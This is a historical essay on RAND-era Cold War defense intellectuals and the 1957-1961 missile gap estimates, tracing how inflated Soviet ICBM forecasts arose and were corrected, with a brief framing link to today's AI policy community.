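# Errors and Escalation among Cold War Defense Intellectuals, and the Comparison with AI Policy Experts

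## Who the defense intellectuals were and what they set out to prevent

The defense intellectuals were American civilian scholars and analysts who, from the late 1940s on, developed ideas about nuclear war and advised the US government on them. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by Air Force contracts. Others taught at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yale or Princeton. General Thomas D. White used the term in the title of a 1963 magazine article. The defense intellectuals set out to prevent the Soviet Union from launching a surprise attack on the United States or using the threat of one as blackmail.

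Critics argue that the defense intellectuals instead did harm by helping to spread a false alarm about Soviet missiles (the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961), supplying arguments for a build-up that continued after the alarm ended, and providing theories of bargaining to the officials who planned the bombing of North Vietnam. Defenders dispute these charges and say they overstate the intellectuals' influence. More recently, people who worry about artificial intelligence have taken an interest in this history. Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* compares RAND in the late 1950s with the community that now studies the risks of advanced AI.

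The first of the defense intellectuals was Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale in August 1945. According to Air Force Magazine, he gave up studying sea power within days of Hiroshima and started a book about the bomb. He joined RAND in 1951. Albert Wohlstetter led RAND's best-known study, on the safety of American bomber bases. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, wrote *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). William Kaufmann, another RAND strategist, published an essay on the requirements of deterrence in 1956. Thomas Schelling, an economist, developed a theory of bargaining between enemies. In *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979), he credited Brodie above anyone else with teaching the field to think about survival in a nuclear world. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist and former Marine officer, joined RAND's permanent staff in 1959 and became famous in 1971 for leaking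 the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### How civilians came to plan for nuclear war

In the Second World War the British and American forces hired scientists to work out how best to use new weapons. The British called this operational research. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes the physicist P.M.S. Blackett's work for Britain's Coastal Command in 1941, when its aircraft were damaging few German submarines. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a submarine that spotted an aircraft had time, on average, to dive that far. Blackett's group found in the combat records that crews lost sight of any submarine that deep, and that the ones they could still see and hit had spotted the aircraft late and reached only about 25 feet. Coastal Command changed the setting, and its results improved so much that captured submariners thought the British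 had a new explosive.

General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, feared that peace would send such scientists back to universities and industry. He pledged $10 million of unspent wartime research money to a civilian group at the Douglas Aircraft Company, which in 1948 became the RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit. According to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, Air Force contracts made up 56 percent of RAND's work in the 1950s and other sponsors 7 percent, leaving more than a third for research RAND chose itself.

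RAND's early staff worked mostly on the technical side of weapons. John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, was keen on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices. To apply it to real conflicts, he needed people who could say what governments value and how they behave, so in 1947 he persuaded RAND to bring in economists and political scientists.

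Nuclear war gave these newcomers an opening that earlier wars had not, because nobody, military or civilian, had fought an enemy who could retaliate with atomic bombs. The United States had dropped two on a country that had none. Brodie argued in 1946 that the armed forces had so far existed to win wars and must now exist chiefly to avert them, a change that made a record of winning wars a weaker qualification. Ben Buley, writing on American strategic thought, adds that the military tended to regard war as the failure of politics, while the civilians wanted to use scientific methods to make force serve policy again. Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, also defends having civilians in the field, because if none of them know the subject, either ignorant civilians will make the decisions or the military will make them alone.

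Secrecy added to the strategists' standing. In 1956 Blackett, who had come to think the nuclear balance fairly stable, wrote that the public could safely disregard the chance of some hidden invention upsetting its judgments. A few pages later he wrongly doubted a report that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, used the mistake to show how far an able outsider could go wrong without the classified facts. But the comparison with wartime research made the nuclear strategists' theories seem better tested than they were. Blackett had been able to check his wartime advice against the number of submarines hit, while no one could check a theory of nuclear war that way.

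### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. If Soviet leaders expect to lose Moscow for destroying New York, they have a reason not to attack it. Brodie had stated the main condition for deterrence by 1946. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, he wrote that the first step in American security was to guarantee the possibility of "retaliation in kind".

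Wohlstetter thought it badly wrong to conclude, as many people did, that peace would look after itself once both sides had the bomb. A first strike is a surprise attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before he can use them. Wohlstetter argued that the only force that deters is a second-strike force, one that can survive such an attack and still retaliate. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that the Russians would be mad to attack even if they had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the bombers would reach their targets. Even at ten separate sites, in very strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack.

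He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defending fighters and missiles, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The losses compound from one hurdle to the next. As an illustration, if a force starts with a hundred bombers and half of those remaining fail at each of the last five hurdles, about three destroy their targets.

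Matching the enemy's numbers was therefore the wrong test, and a large force on a few exposed airfields might tempt an enemy to attack it. Wohlstetter also complained of "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", meaning forecasts that assumed the enemy would attack by the route that gave the most warning. He wanted planners to ask what would suit a sensible Russian planner. That is sound advice, but it can easily lead to worst-case analysis, which means planning against the most an opponent could do instead of what he will probably do. The arithmetic of the six hurdles shows what an attacker with enough accurate missiles could achieve, but not whether Soviet leaders meant to build those missiles or would have risked firing them.

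### Systems analysis

*The Science of Strategy*, a chapter on deterrence theory, names game theory and systems analysis as RAND's two signature methods. Systems analysis compares whole military programmes by their modelled cost and effect, rather than individual bombers by their speed. For example, an analyst asks which combination of bombers, bases, tankers and defences would, for a given sum, get the most weapons to their targets after an enemy attack.

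RAND's first big attempt failed. Prasad and Schneider describe a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union that covered some 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers to find the most damage at the least cost. War planners found it of little use because optimizing a single quantity gave simplistic answers to a many-sided question.

Wohlstetter led a study of air bases, completed at RAND in 1954, that did much better. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, had 32 bases across Europe and Asia. Wohlstetter's team found that low-flying Soviet aircraft could evade radar and destroy the American bombers on the ground, and it recommended keeping the bombers at several sites in the United States. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the force, resisted. Wohlstetter went around him to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining, who accepted the recommendations. The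 episode is decent evidence that RAND didn't simply write what the Air Force paid for. It probably also made the analysts more confident in their methods than one success justified.

### Who estimated, who advised and who decided

The intelligence agencies, not RAND, counted Soviet weapons for the government. They set out their agreed judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). From 1950 the Office of National Estimates, part of the CIA, ran the process. It first sent the agencies the questions that the estimate had to answer. The State Department and the armed services sent back contributions, the Office's staff wrote a draft, and a panel of senior officers, the Board of National Estimates, revised it. Representatives of the agencies then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, with a Board member chairing. Finally, the agencies' intelligence chiefs met under the Director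 of Central Intelligence, who was responsible for the finished paper. An average estimate took six to eight weeks, and the big ones on Soviet forces often took six to eight months.

An agency that could not accept a passage could dissent in a footnote, largely in its own words. Agencies could not outvote the Board, so even three that agreed with one another against it had to dissent in footnotes. This kept the text clear and the disagreement visible, but readers had to judge for themselves why an agency had dissented. In the late 1950s, for example, the Board expected the Soviet Union to add only modestly to its heavy jet bombers. The Air Force, which wanted a large fleet of B-52 bombers for itself, dissented and predicted a considerable increase.

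The wording of estimates also caused trouble. A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the Board asked its members what that meant, one put the odds at about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack and another at 20 to 80. Learning from past estimates was even harder. From 1956 the Office spent almost three years checking about a hundred of them against later events, but it often had only a newer estimate to check them against, and it was glad when the exercise lapsed. Custom also discouraged a dissenter from using a later footnote to point out that he had been right.

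The estimators judged what weapons the Soviet Union had or would have, and by convention did not propose policy. RAND analysts started from these estimates and recommended forces and plans, but had no authority to order them. They also did not see all the evidence. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that when American satellites photographed the Soviet missile sites in 1961, only a handful of people at RAND had the clearance to know about the photographs. Appointed officials made the decisions or advised a president who did. Academic consultants kept their university posts, published openly and gave advice on the side.

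People moved between these jobs, which is one reason later critics fail to distinguish them. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired many of RAND's civilian strategists (Li 2016), and those who took Pentagon posts had a responsibility they had not had at RAND. An author's note to an article by Schelling lists him as a Harvard professor, a former member of RAND's senior staff and a former government economist. Ellsberg worked for RAND and also drafted plans for nuclear war as a consultant to the Defense Department, but the reviewer of his memoir in Commonweal insists that Ellsberg never made policy and only advised some of those who did.

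### Working at RAND

*Are you really in a race?* quotes at length from Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, which describes life at RAND. In his first summer there, in 1958, he worked seventy-hour weeks, reading secret studies until late every night. The lights in the building stayed on all night because people came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, did not join a generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect on it. When a former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg answered that he would gladly do the work without pay. He wrote that his colleagues felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world".

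They also believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president did. Secrecy reinforced that belief and shut people out. At dinner parties, two or three men at a time would gather in a corner to share secrets, since their wives had no clearances, and Ellsberg could remember only three professional women at RAND who had them. Rank mattered little within the group. At his first meeting Ellsberg, a novice whose job was to take notes, offered an opinion, and Kahn told him flatly that he was wrong. Ellsberg was delighted, because he and his friends had argued that way as undergraduates.

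Prasad and Schneider likewise report that new ideas had to get past "murder boards". But the participants shared a view of the enemy, so they could argue fiercely over how many bombers would survive an attack without asking whether anyone was planning one. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he and his colleagues saw the Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons, certain to make every effort to gain the power to destroy or blackmail the United States.

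Commonweal's reviewer is much harsher, calling the nuclear strategists intellectual scam artists who needed the threat of war to keep their contracts. The pension story suggests that Ellsberg, at least, was not simply cynical, though he published the memoir decades later, when he opposed nuclear weapons and was describing how he had changed his mind. Sincere people can still have a stake in the danger they study. In *Omnicide*, Ellsberg writes that officials and consultants keep quiet about war plans to keep their clearances and access.

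### Four kinds of fault, and the problem of blame

Critics who say the experts got it wrong can mean at least four things. The experts may have relied on a wrong estimate, such as a false figure for Soviet missiles. They may have held a wrong theory, for instance that an opponent will give way if the pressure on him rises in steps. Their method of reasoning may have been flawed, so that it produced bad advice even from good figures. The study with the 400,000 configurations is a small example, since it searched for the wrong thing and better data would not have fixed that. Finally, the experts may have kept defending a programme after the facts behind it had changed.

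Different people are responsible for each of these. An analyst who reasons correctly from a bad Air Force figure has not made the estimator's mistake, though he may have trusted the figure too easily. An official who learns the true figure and keeps building anyway can't blame the estimate.

Blaming the experts also requires some reason to think events would have gone differently without them, and RAND's study of the hydrogen bomb shows how hard that is to establish. In December 1951 Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the physicist Ernst Plesset and the missile specialist Jim Lipp began laying circles of blast damage over maps. They found that fifty-five twenty-megaton bombs would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Lipp could not bear the work and left after three weeks. The other three were horrified too, but they agreed that the United States had to get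 the weapon first, and RAND took the results to the Secretaries of Defense and State and to President Truman.

American Heritage credits these briefings with helping build support for the bomb and for a second weapons laboratory. But Truman had publicly ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, nearly two years before the study began, and the physicist Edward Teller was already lobbying hard for it with allies in the Air Force and Congress. Brodie's main conclusion, that bombing Soviet cities no longer served any purpose, persuaded few of the people who heard it. They were impressed instead by the size of the explosion and by his suggestion that the new bomb could stop the Red Army on the battlefield.

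## The missile gap estimates, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, far more than the United States planned to have, and critics of the government called this difference the missile gap. The gap did not exist, and the Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961, when the first forecast had allowed for as many as 500 missiles.

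The agencies revised their forecast for mid-1961 several times, and the armed services often disagreed with the CIA about it.

| Date of estimate | Agreed figure, or the CIA's | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | same | same |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
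| September 1961 | 10–25 | same | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The December 1957 figure comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes CIA officer Howard Stoertz's November 1968 review of the estimates. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures come from that month's estimate. The other figures, including the later count, come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (2011), a study by CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter.

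### The bomber gap

The figure of 500 may be older than the missile scare. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier alarm about bombers. American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers at an air display in Moscow in July 1955. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. Its analysts worked out the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that production would speed up with practice and that a second factory would follow. On those assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had separately found that a Soviet attack on the United States would need about 500 bombers, and the analysts took the match as confirmation.

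A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor used the numbers on the bombers' tails to find the flaw in the forecast. The Air Force thought the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, which meant some tail numbers should have ended in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The photographs showed only endings such as 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34. The markings also showed when the factory had finished each plane. About as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, which left no time to build six more planes between 24 and 31. The factory was working in batches of five, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Soviets had inflated the 1955 count by flying the same planes past repeatedly. Kaplan's chapter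 treats that story as unconfirmed speculation.

The Air Force replied that Proctor's sample was too small. Sputnik went up before the dispute was settled, and the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. They kept the belief behind it, that the Soviet Union wanted a force big enough to attack a long list of American targets, and concluded that it had decided to build that force with missiles instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence in effect changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The declassified parts of the CIA review don't mention this substitution, but they list the Soviet cutback in bombers, "presumably in favor of missiles", among the things that influenced the estimators.

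### From 500 to 200

The agencies issued their first alarming estimate on 10 December 1957. They expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, thought the Soviet Union could have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961, and suspected that it was running a crash programme. (Kaplan dates the 500 to an estimate of 12 November and gives the Soviets until the end of 1961 or 1962 to reach it. The CIA's own papers support the December date and the earlier deadline.)

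The missile tests soon failed to fit this forecast. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs, and they had not fired any for some time. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM and expected to test a missile at least twenty times before calling it ready. He therefore told Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, that the CIA must be missing most of the Soviet tests. An interagency committee searched for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier was not convinced, and his ally Senator Stuart Symington told President Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. Over the following months Dulles's staff came to believe that the forecast was wrong, but they had no better one to replace it.

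In August 1959 Dulles consulted the Hyland Panel, a group of missile specialists chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests by July, but they had carried out 15. Parkinson and Potter report that the panel now called the pace of the programme "deliberate" and expected only about ten operational missiles in the short term. But it thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 by late 1962.

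In their February 1960 estimate, US intelligence agencies switched to counting Soviet launchers, because a missile without a launcher is of little use at the start of a war. They forecast 10 launchers for January 1960, 35 for the middle of that year and 140 to 200 for mid-1961. The low figures assumed the output of one factory and the high figures the output of two. The Army and Navy preferred the low end. The Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme, but its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, dissented, arguing that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would not be satisfied with enough missiles to deter or pre-empt an attack. He forecast 640 launchers for mid-1963, compared with the agreed forecast of 350 to 450.

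By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so they printed three, in an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force predicted 700 Soviet launchers in mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. On the Air Force's figures, Soviet planners could be highly confident by mid-1961 of damaging most of the Strategic Air Command's bomber bases, and on the CIA's figures, by late that year. On the Army and Navy's figures, the Soviet Union could devastate American cities in 1961 but could not disable the bombers that would retaliate.

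### The correction, and the figure of four

The U-2, an American spy plane, had photographed the Soviet test ranges but only some of the sites where the agencies thought missiles were likely to be deployed. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected ICBM bases in the north. That August a CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any ICBMs. In June the agencies cut their estimate for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100 ICBMs. They cut it again in September, after new satellite photographs showed them what a Soviet missile base looked like.

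Ellsberg later said that the September estimate had counted four missiles. The text, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gives 10 to 25 launchers. The estimate explained the low end as a "token" salvo from a few launchers at the Tyuratam test range and at one other base, perhaps Plesetsk. Plesetsk, according to the estimate, might have as few as two launchers, though "four or more" was possible. The high end allowed for undiscovered bases, since the estimate claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely areas. Ellsberg's figure of four is the right number of launchers, but it comes from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. Parkinson and Potter use that figure for both mid-1960 and mid-1961.

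Only the Air Force dissented in September. It believed that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 100 in mid-1962 and 250 in mid-1963. Its intelligence chief pointed to continued test firings of the first missile, the possibility of adapting the new launch pads to fit it, and the 18 months since the missile became fit for use. He also argued that the aggressiveness of Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. This was his least convincing reason, since a government that wanted to hide its weakness would have behaved the same way. The Soviets had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The latter figure was within the range of 75 to 125 that the other agencies had forecast with the help of photographs of the bases.

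### How the estimators went wrong

Stoertz had been a Soviet specialist on the staff that drafted the estimates, so in 1968 he was partly reviewing his own work. This is a reason for some caution about his conclusion that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but "did not cause it". His account of the mistakes is more persuasive because it is specific and reflects badly on the agencies.

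The estimators began with very little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. American radar and listening posts could track Soviet test flights, which made it possible to measure the missile's range and estimate its accuracy and the weight of its warhead. They could not show how many missiles the factories were making or where the army was putting them. In an annex to the June estimate, the CIA (1961) said it had good information on bomber production and existing bomber units, but that its missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought. It described the trends as "only dimly seen". In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and classed none of the others as even probable.

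The estimators decided that this lack of evidence did not show a lack of missiles. That was reasonable up to a point, since they had not photographed most of the country, but a large programme is harder to hide than a small one. Roland Inlow, who worked with Proctor on the problem, used American experience to calculate that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in the photography could explain the missing launch sites, but not why so large an effort had left no other trace. Suppose, for illustration, that a 500-missile programme had a 90 percent chance of leaving some clear sign by 1960 and a ten-missile programme had a 20 percent chance. Finding no sign would then be eight times as likely if the programme was small (80 percent against 10), so the analysts could have moved their estimate a long way towards the lower number without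 complete coverage.

They also assumed that the Soviets would build at a steady rate. For planning purposes they took the first missiles to be ready on 1 January 1960, 18 months before mid-1961. At 8 new launchers a month, the Soviet Union would have 144 by mid-1961, and at 11 a month it would have 198. These totals nearly match the range of 140 to 200 in the February 1960 estimate. (The agencies' own forecast began more slowly, with 35 launchers in mid-1960, and then rose by about 9 to 14 a month.) The range covered only uncertainty about the speed of building, not the possibility that the Soviet government would put up four launchers and stop.

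The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a powerful and reliable rocket but a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed an enormous amount of equipment at each base, and could not be kept fueled for long. In 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and wait for a smaller one. The Soviets had kept test-firing the SS-6 after that decision, and the estimators had taken the tests as a sign that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely.

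Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961, in the same CIA file, that he and his colleagues would have preferred to make no numerical estimate of Soviet ICBM production and deployment. But because the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States had no answer, he wrote, they did not have "the option whether or not to talk in numbers". American defence planners also needed figures. Kent's position is understandable, but readers could not easily tell which numbers in an estimate came from years of test data and which came from guesswork.

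Readers then treated what the Soviet Union could do as what it would do. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former State Department and Senate official, says the public debate made a false comparison between the number of missiles the Soviets could deploy and the number the United States planned to deploy. In late 1957 the United States planned to have only 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had been based on theoretical Soviet capability, while the new estimate was based on what the Soviets would probably do. The new approach was better, but it produced lower numbers at the start of an election year. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Some officials also disliked the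 change. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, still wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could have.

The estimates rested on a belief about what Soviet leaders wanted. The estimators looked at how many American targets a Soviet force could threaten and reasoned that the Soviets would hurry to build one while the bomber bases were exposed, until about 1961. A small Soviet force therefore seemed to make no sense. Kaplan told the Kennedy Library audience that nearly everyone in intelligence believed the Soviet Union was planning a first strike, and that CIA analysts were reluctant even to consider a figure of a dozen missiles because that was too few for one. Naftali, who has worked on the Soviet records, said that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking a first-strike force.

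British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', some of it perhaps identical, but their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. For most of the period they did relatively badly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not the United States. The two countries' analysts started from different assumptions, and both intelligence establishments were somewhat conservative. The comparison suggests that thin evidence alone did not produce the American figures. It doesn't show that the British were better at reasoning in general, since they lost their advantage on the shorter-range missiles. The Americans had less to correct on those missiles. Their September 1961 estimate cut the ICBM figure sharply but left the figure for the Soviet medium-range force essentially unchanged, at 250 to 300 launchers.

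### Khrushchev's bluff, the Air Force and the 1960 election

Khrushchev encouraged the American overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June repeated the claim as fact. He also boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". When his son asked him why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power. According to Naftali, Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend on developing missiles that would take years to arrive, and to cut other forces to spend more on consumer goods. He bluffed to cover the years until the new missiles were ready. He may also have been able to find out how well the bluff was working, because according to the historian John Prados, a Soviet spy on the staff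 of the Joint Chiefs, William Whalen, had access to the American estimates.

Some Americans had their own reasons to believe him. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate and Convair would help build. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command went further than the rest of the Air Force. They gave briefings claiming that the Soviets had already deployed ICBMs and were hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that no failure to find a missile could disprove. The Army and Navy forecasts were the closest to the truth, although those services also had a stake in the estimates. They competed with the Air Force for money and gained from low figures, and Kaplan reports that many people at the CIA and in the Air Force dismissed their forecasts partly for that reason. These critics also distrusted the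 Navy's intelligence office because its head had for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

Eisenhower was calmer about the missile gap than his critics. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that the estimate had rested on many false assumptions. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2 flights and a radar station in Turkey that monitored the Soviet tests. But he would not reveal these sources, even to Symington, so he could only ask the public and Congress to trust him.

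Senator John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his campaigns for the Senate in 1958 and for the presidency in 1960. On television in October 1960 he said that the Soviets were going to be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Thielmann does not blame him much for the numbers, which came from the intelligence agencies, but cites a study that found he preferred the Air Force's figures to what Eisenhower's officials had told him. Kennedy argued for this preference by saying that nobody could be certain of either security or disaster, so he would rather err on the side of security. That argument supports insuring against a possible danger, but he was telling voters that the Soviet lead was coming. As president he joked about the matter in a recorded conversation with his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara blamed the myth on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy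 said he was one of those who had spread it.

### What the outside experts contributed

The experts who worked most closely on the numbers were engineers and scientists. According to the CIA review, the agency consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, in addition to the Hyland panel. Their record is mixed. In 1959 the panel talked the agencies out of assuming a crash programme, but they still forecast hundreds of missiles. When the panel met again in September 1961, it concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads and could not carry out an adequate first strike. Arthur Raymond, a vice president of RAND, was a member that time. No source attributes the figure of 500 to a RAND strategist.

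The Gaither Report did more to spread the alarm. Eisenhower had asked a panel of outsiders for a second opinion on early warning and on protecting the population from a Soviet attack. Their secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, is dated 7 November 1957. The panel warned of a coming year of maximum danger, when a surprise attack might destroy so much of the American force that the rest could not retaliate in strength. Kaplan believes the panel meant 1961. The report soon leaked, and a newspaper ran the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". The report gave the public a date to fear and gave Eisenhower's opponents a document he had commissioned that seemed to support them. The panel finished a month before the December estimate, so it cannot have taken the figure of 500 from there. According to Kaplan, its members could not have known how little evidence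 the intelligence forecasts rested on.

Wohlstetter published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. "The Delicate Balance of Terror" argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that survive a first strike, an idea that was new to most of its readers. Kaplan thinks the essay let people express their fear of Soviet missiles respectably, as a concern about vulnerable forces, without talk of a communist conspiracy. It also gave critics of Eisenhower's defence policy a better argument than the number of rockets.

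Wohlstetter denied that his case depended on counting missiles. His essay had rejected matching the enemy's numbers as a test, and his comments on Kennedy's speeches, made in about 1960 and published in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), repeated the point. He disliked the phrase "missile gap" because it suggested that the trouble had begun with missiles and would soon be over. He also noticed that Kennedy kept moving the start of the gap later. In 1958 Kennedy had said 1960, and by 1960 he was saying 1961, 1962 or 1963.

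Wohlstetter was right about the logic. His argument required the Soviet Union to have enough missiles to destroy most of the American force on the ground, but not necessarily more missiles than the United States had. It still depended, then, on the size of the Soviet force. In 1957 an Air Force panel had considered an attack with three missiles aimed at each bomber base and missile site. The estimators thought that 100 missiles could destroy almost all the bomber bases, which at three missiles per base would mean about 33 bases. At the same rough rate, 50 missiles would destroy about 16 bases, and four would destroy one. The danger to the bombers is therefore severe at 500 missiles, still severe at 150, doubtful at 50, and almost gone at four.

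RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against lower numbers using sensitivity analysis, a standard method in which the analyst changes the main assumptions and checks whether the answer changes too. They had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles, so they also tried 250 and 150. The bombers were still in danger at those numbers, and the result looked solid. They did not try 50, because they didn't know that anyone in the government was predicting so few. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors, including RAND. Kaplan writes that from then on nearly all the analysts there saw only the Air Force's figures, which from 1959 ran well above everyone else's. The Air Force therefore controlled the range of numbers the analysts tested, even though they used the method properly.

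Part of Wohlstetter's case is still sound after the correction. He was writing about the whole 1960s, and a government that waits to see enemy missiles before it protects its bombers may act several years too late. His warning about American bases overseas also holds, since most Soviet medium-range launchers were within range of Europe.

His essay also argued against relying on larger numbers. He calculated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy the squadron if it had no other protection. He reduced the resulting ratio of about 31 to one to ten to one or better, to allow for missiles that failed or missed, and concluded that the United States could not buy safety "by brute numbers" at that ratio. The Air Force adopted the measures that suited it, dispersed bases and bombers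 kept in the air, which gave it reasons to ask for more aircraft. It successfully resisted putting the bombers in underground shelters.

But Wohlstetter also made claims about the near future that depended on how many missiles the Soviets would have. In the essay he told readers to expect a "vast increase in the weight of attack" that the Soviets could deliver with little warning, and said that at critical points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter them. In his comments on Kennedy he went further and called the Eisenhower administration's programme for the 1960s inadequate to assure deterrence. He also conceded there that the growth of the Russian missile force was "connected with some of our defense troubles". When officials replied that there was no "deterrence gap", he accepted their logic but said their facts were wrong. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies,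 apart from the Air Force, judged that the Soviet ICBM force posed "only a limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States.

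## After the correction, 1961 to 1976: a continued build-up and errors in both directions

In the autumn of 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs ready to fire, and the Soviet Union had four launchers. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles alone, ready in underground silos. By then American officials had stopped overestimating the Soviet missile force and begun to underestimate it. In 1976 a panel of outside experts argued that the official estimates still understated the Soviet threat, but several of the panel's forecasts proved too high.

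### The reaction at RAND

Ellsberg heard about the September 1961 estimate at the Pentagon, from people who broke the secrecy rules to tell him. He writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that it contradicted RAND's main studies of bomber vulnerability since 1956, and that he and his colleagues had been working with great urgency on the wrong problems. He also took the estimate as evidence that Soviet leaders had not been trying to disarm the United States, because they had passed up their only chance to do so, between 1959 and 1962, before the Americans had large numbers of missiles in silos and submarines.

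According to Ellsberg, most of his RAND colleagues went on studying the vulnerability of the bombers much as before. They questioned whether the new estimate was reliable and whether it mattered for the years ahead. Nobody he knew considered rethinking the planned build-up. He told The Real News Network that the same omission occurred inside the government. Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence specialist, had reported for an interagency group on what the new estimates meant. The group asked whether American forces were adequate and decided that they were. Garthoff later pointed out that no one had asked whether there could be too many.

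This is one man's recollection, published more than fifty years later, and Ellsberg's colleagues had a better excuse than he gives them. Most had no clearance for the satellite photographs, and Ellsberg could not tell them what he had heard, because they would all have lost their access to secrets if he had spread it. They doubted the new figure because they could not see the evidence for it and had spent years reading much higher ones. They also had reason to keep thinking about the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union might have many more missiles. But none of this explains why they did not consider the size of the American force.

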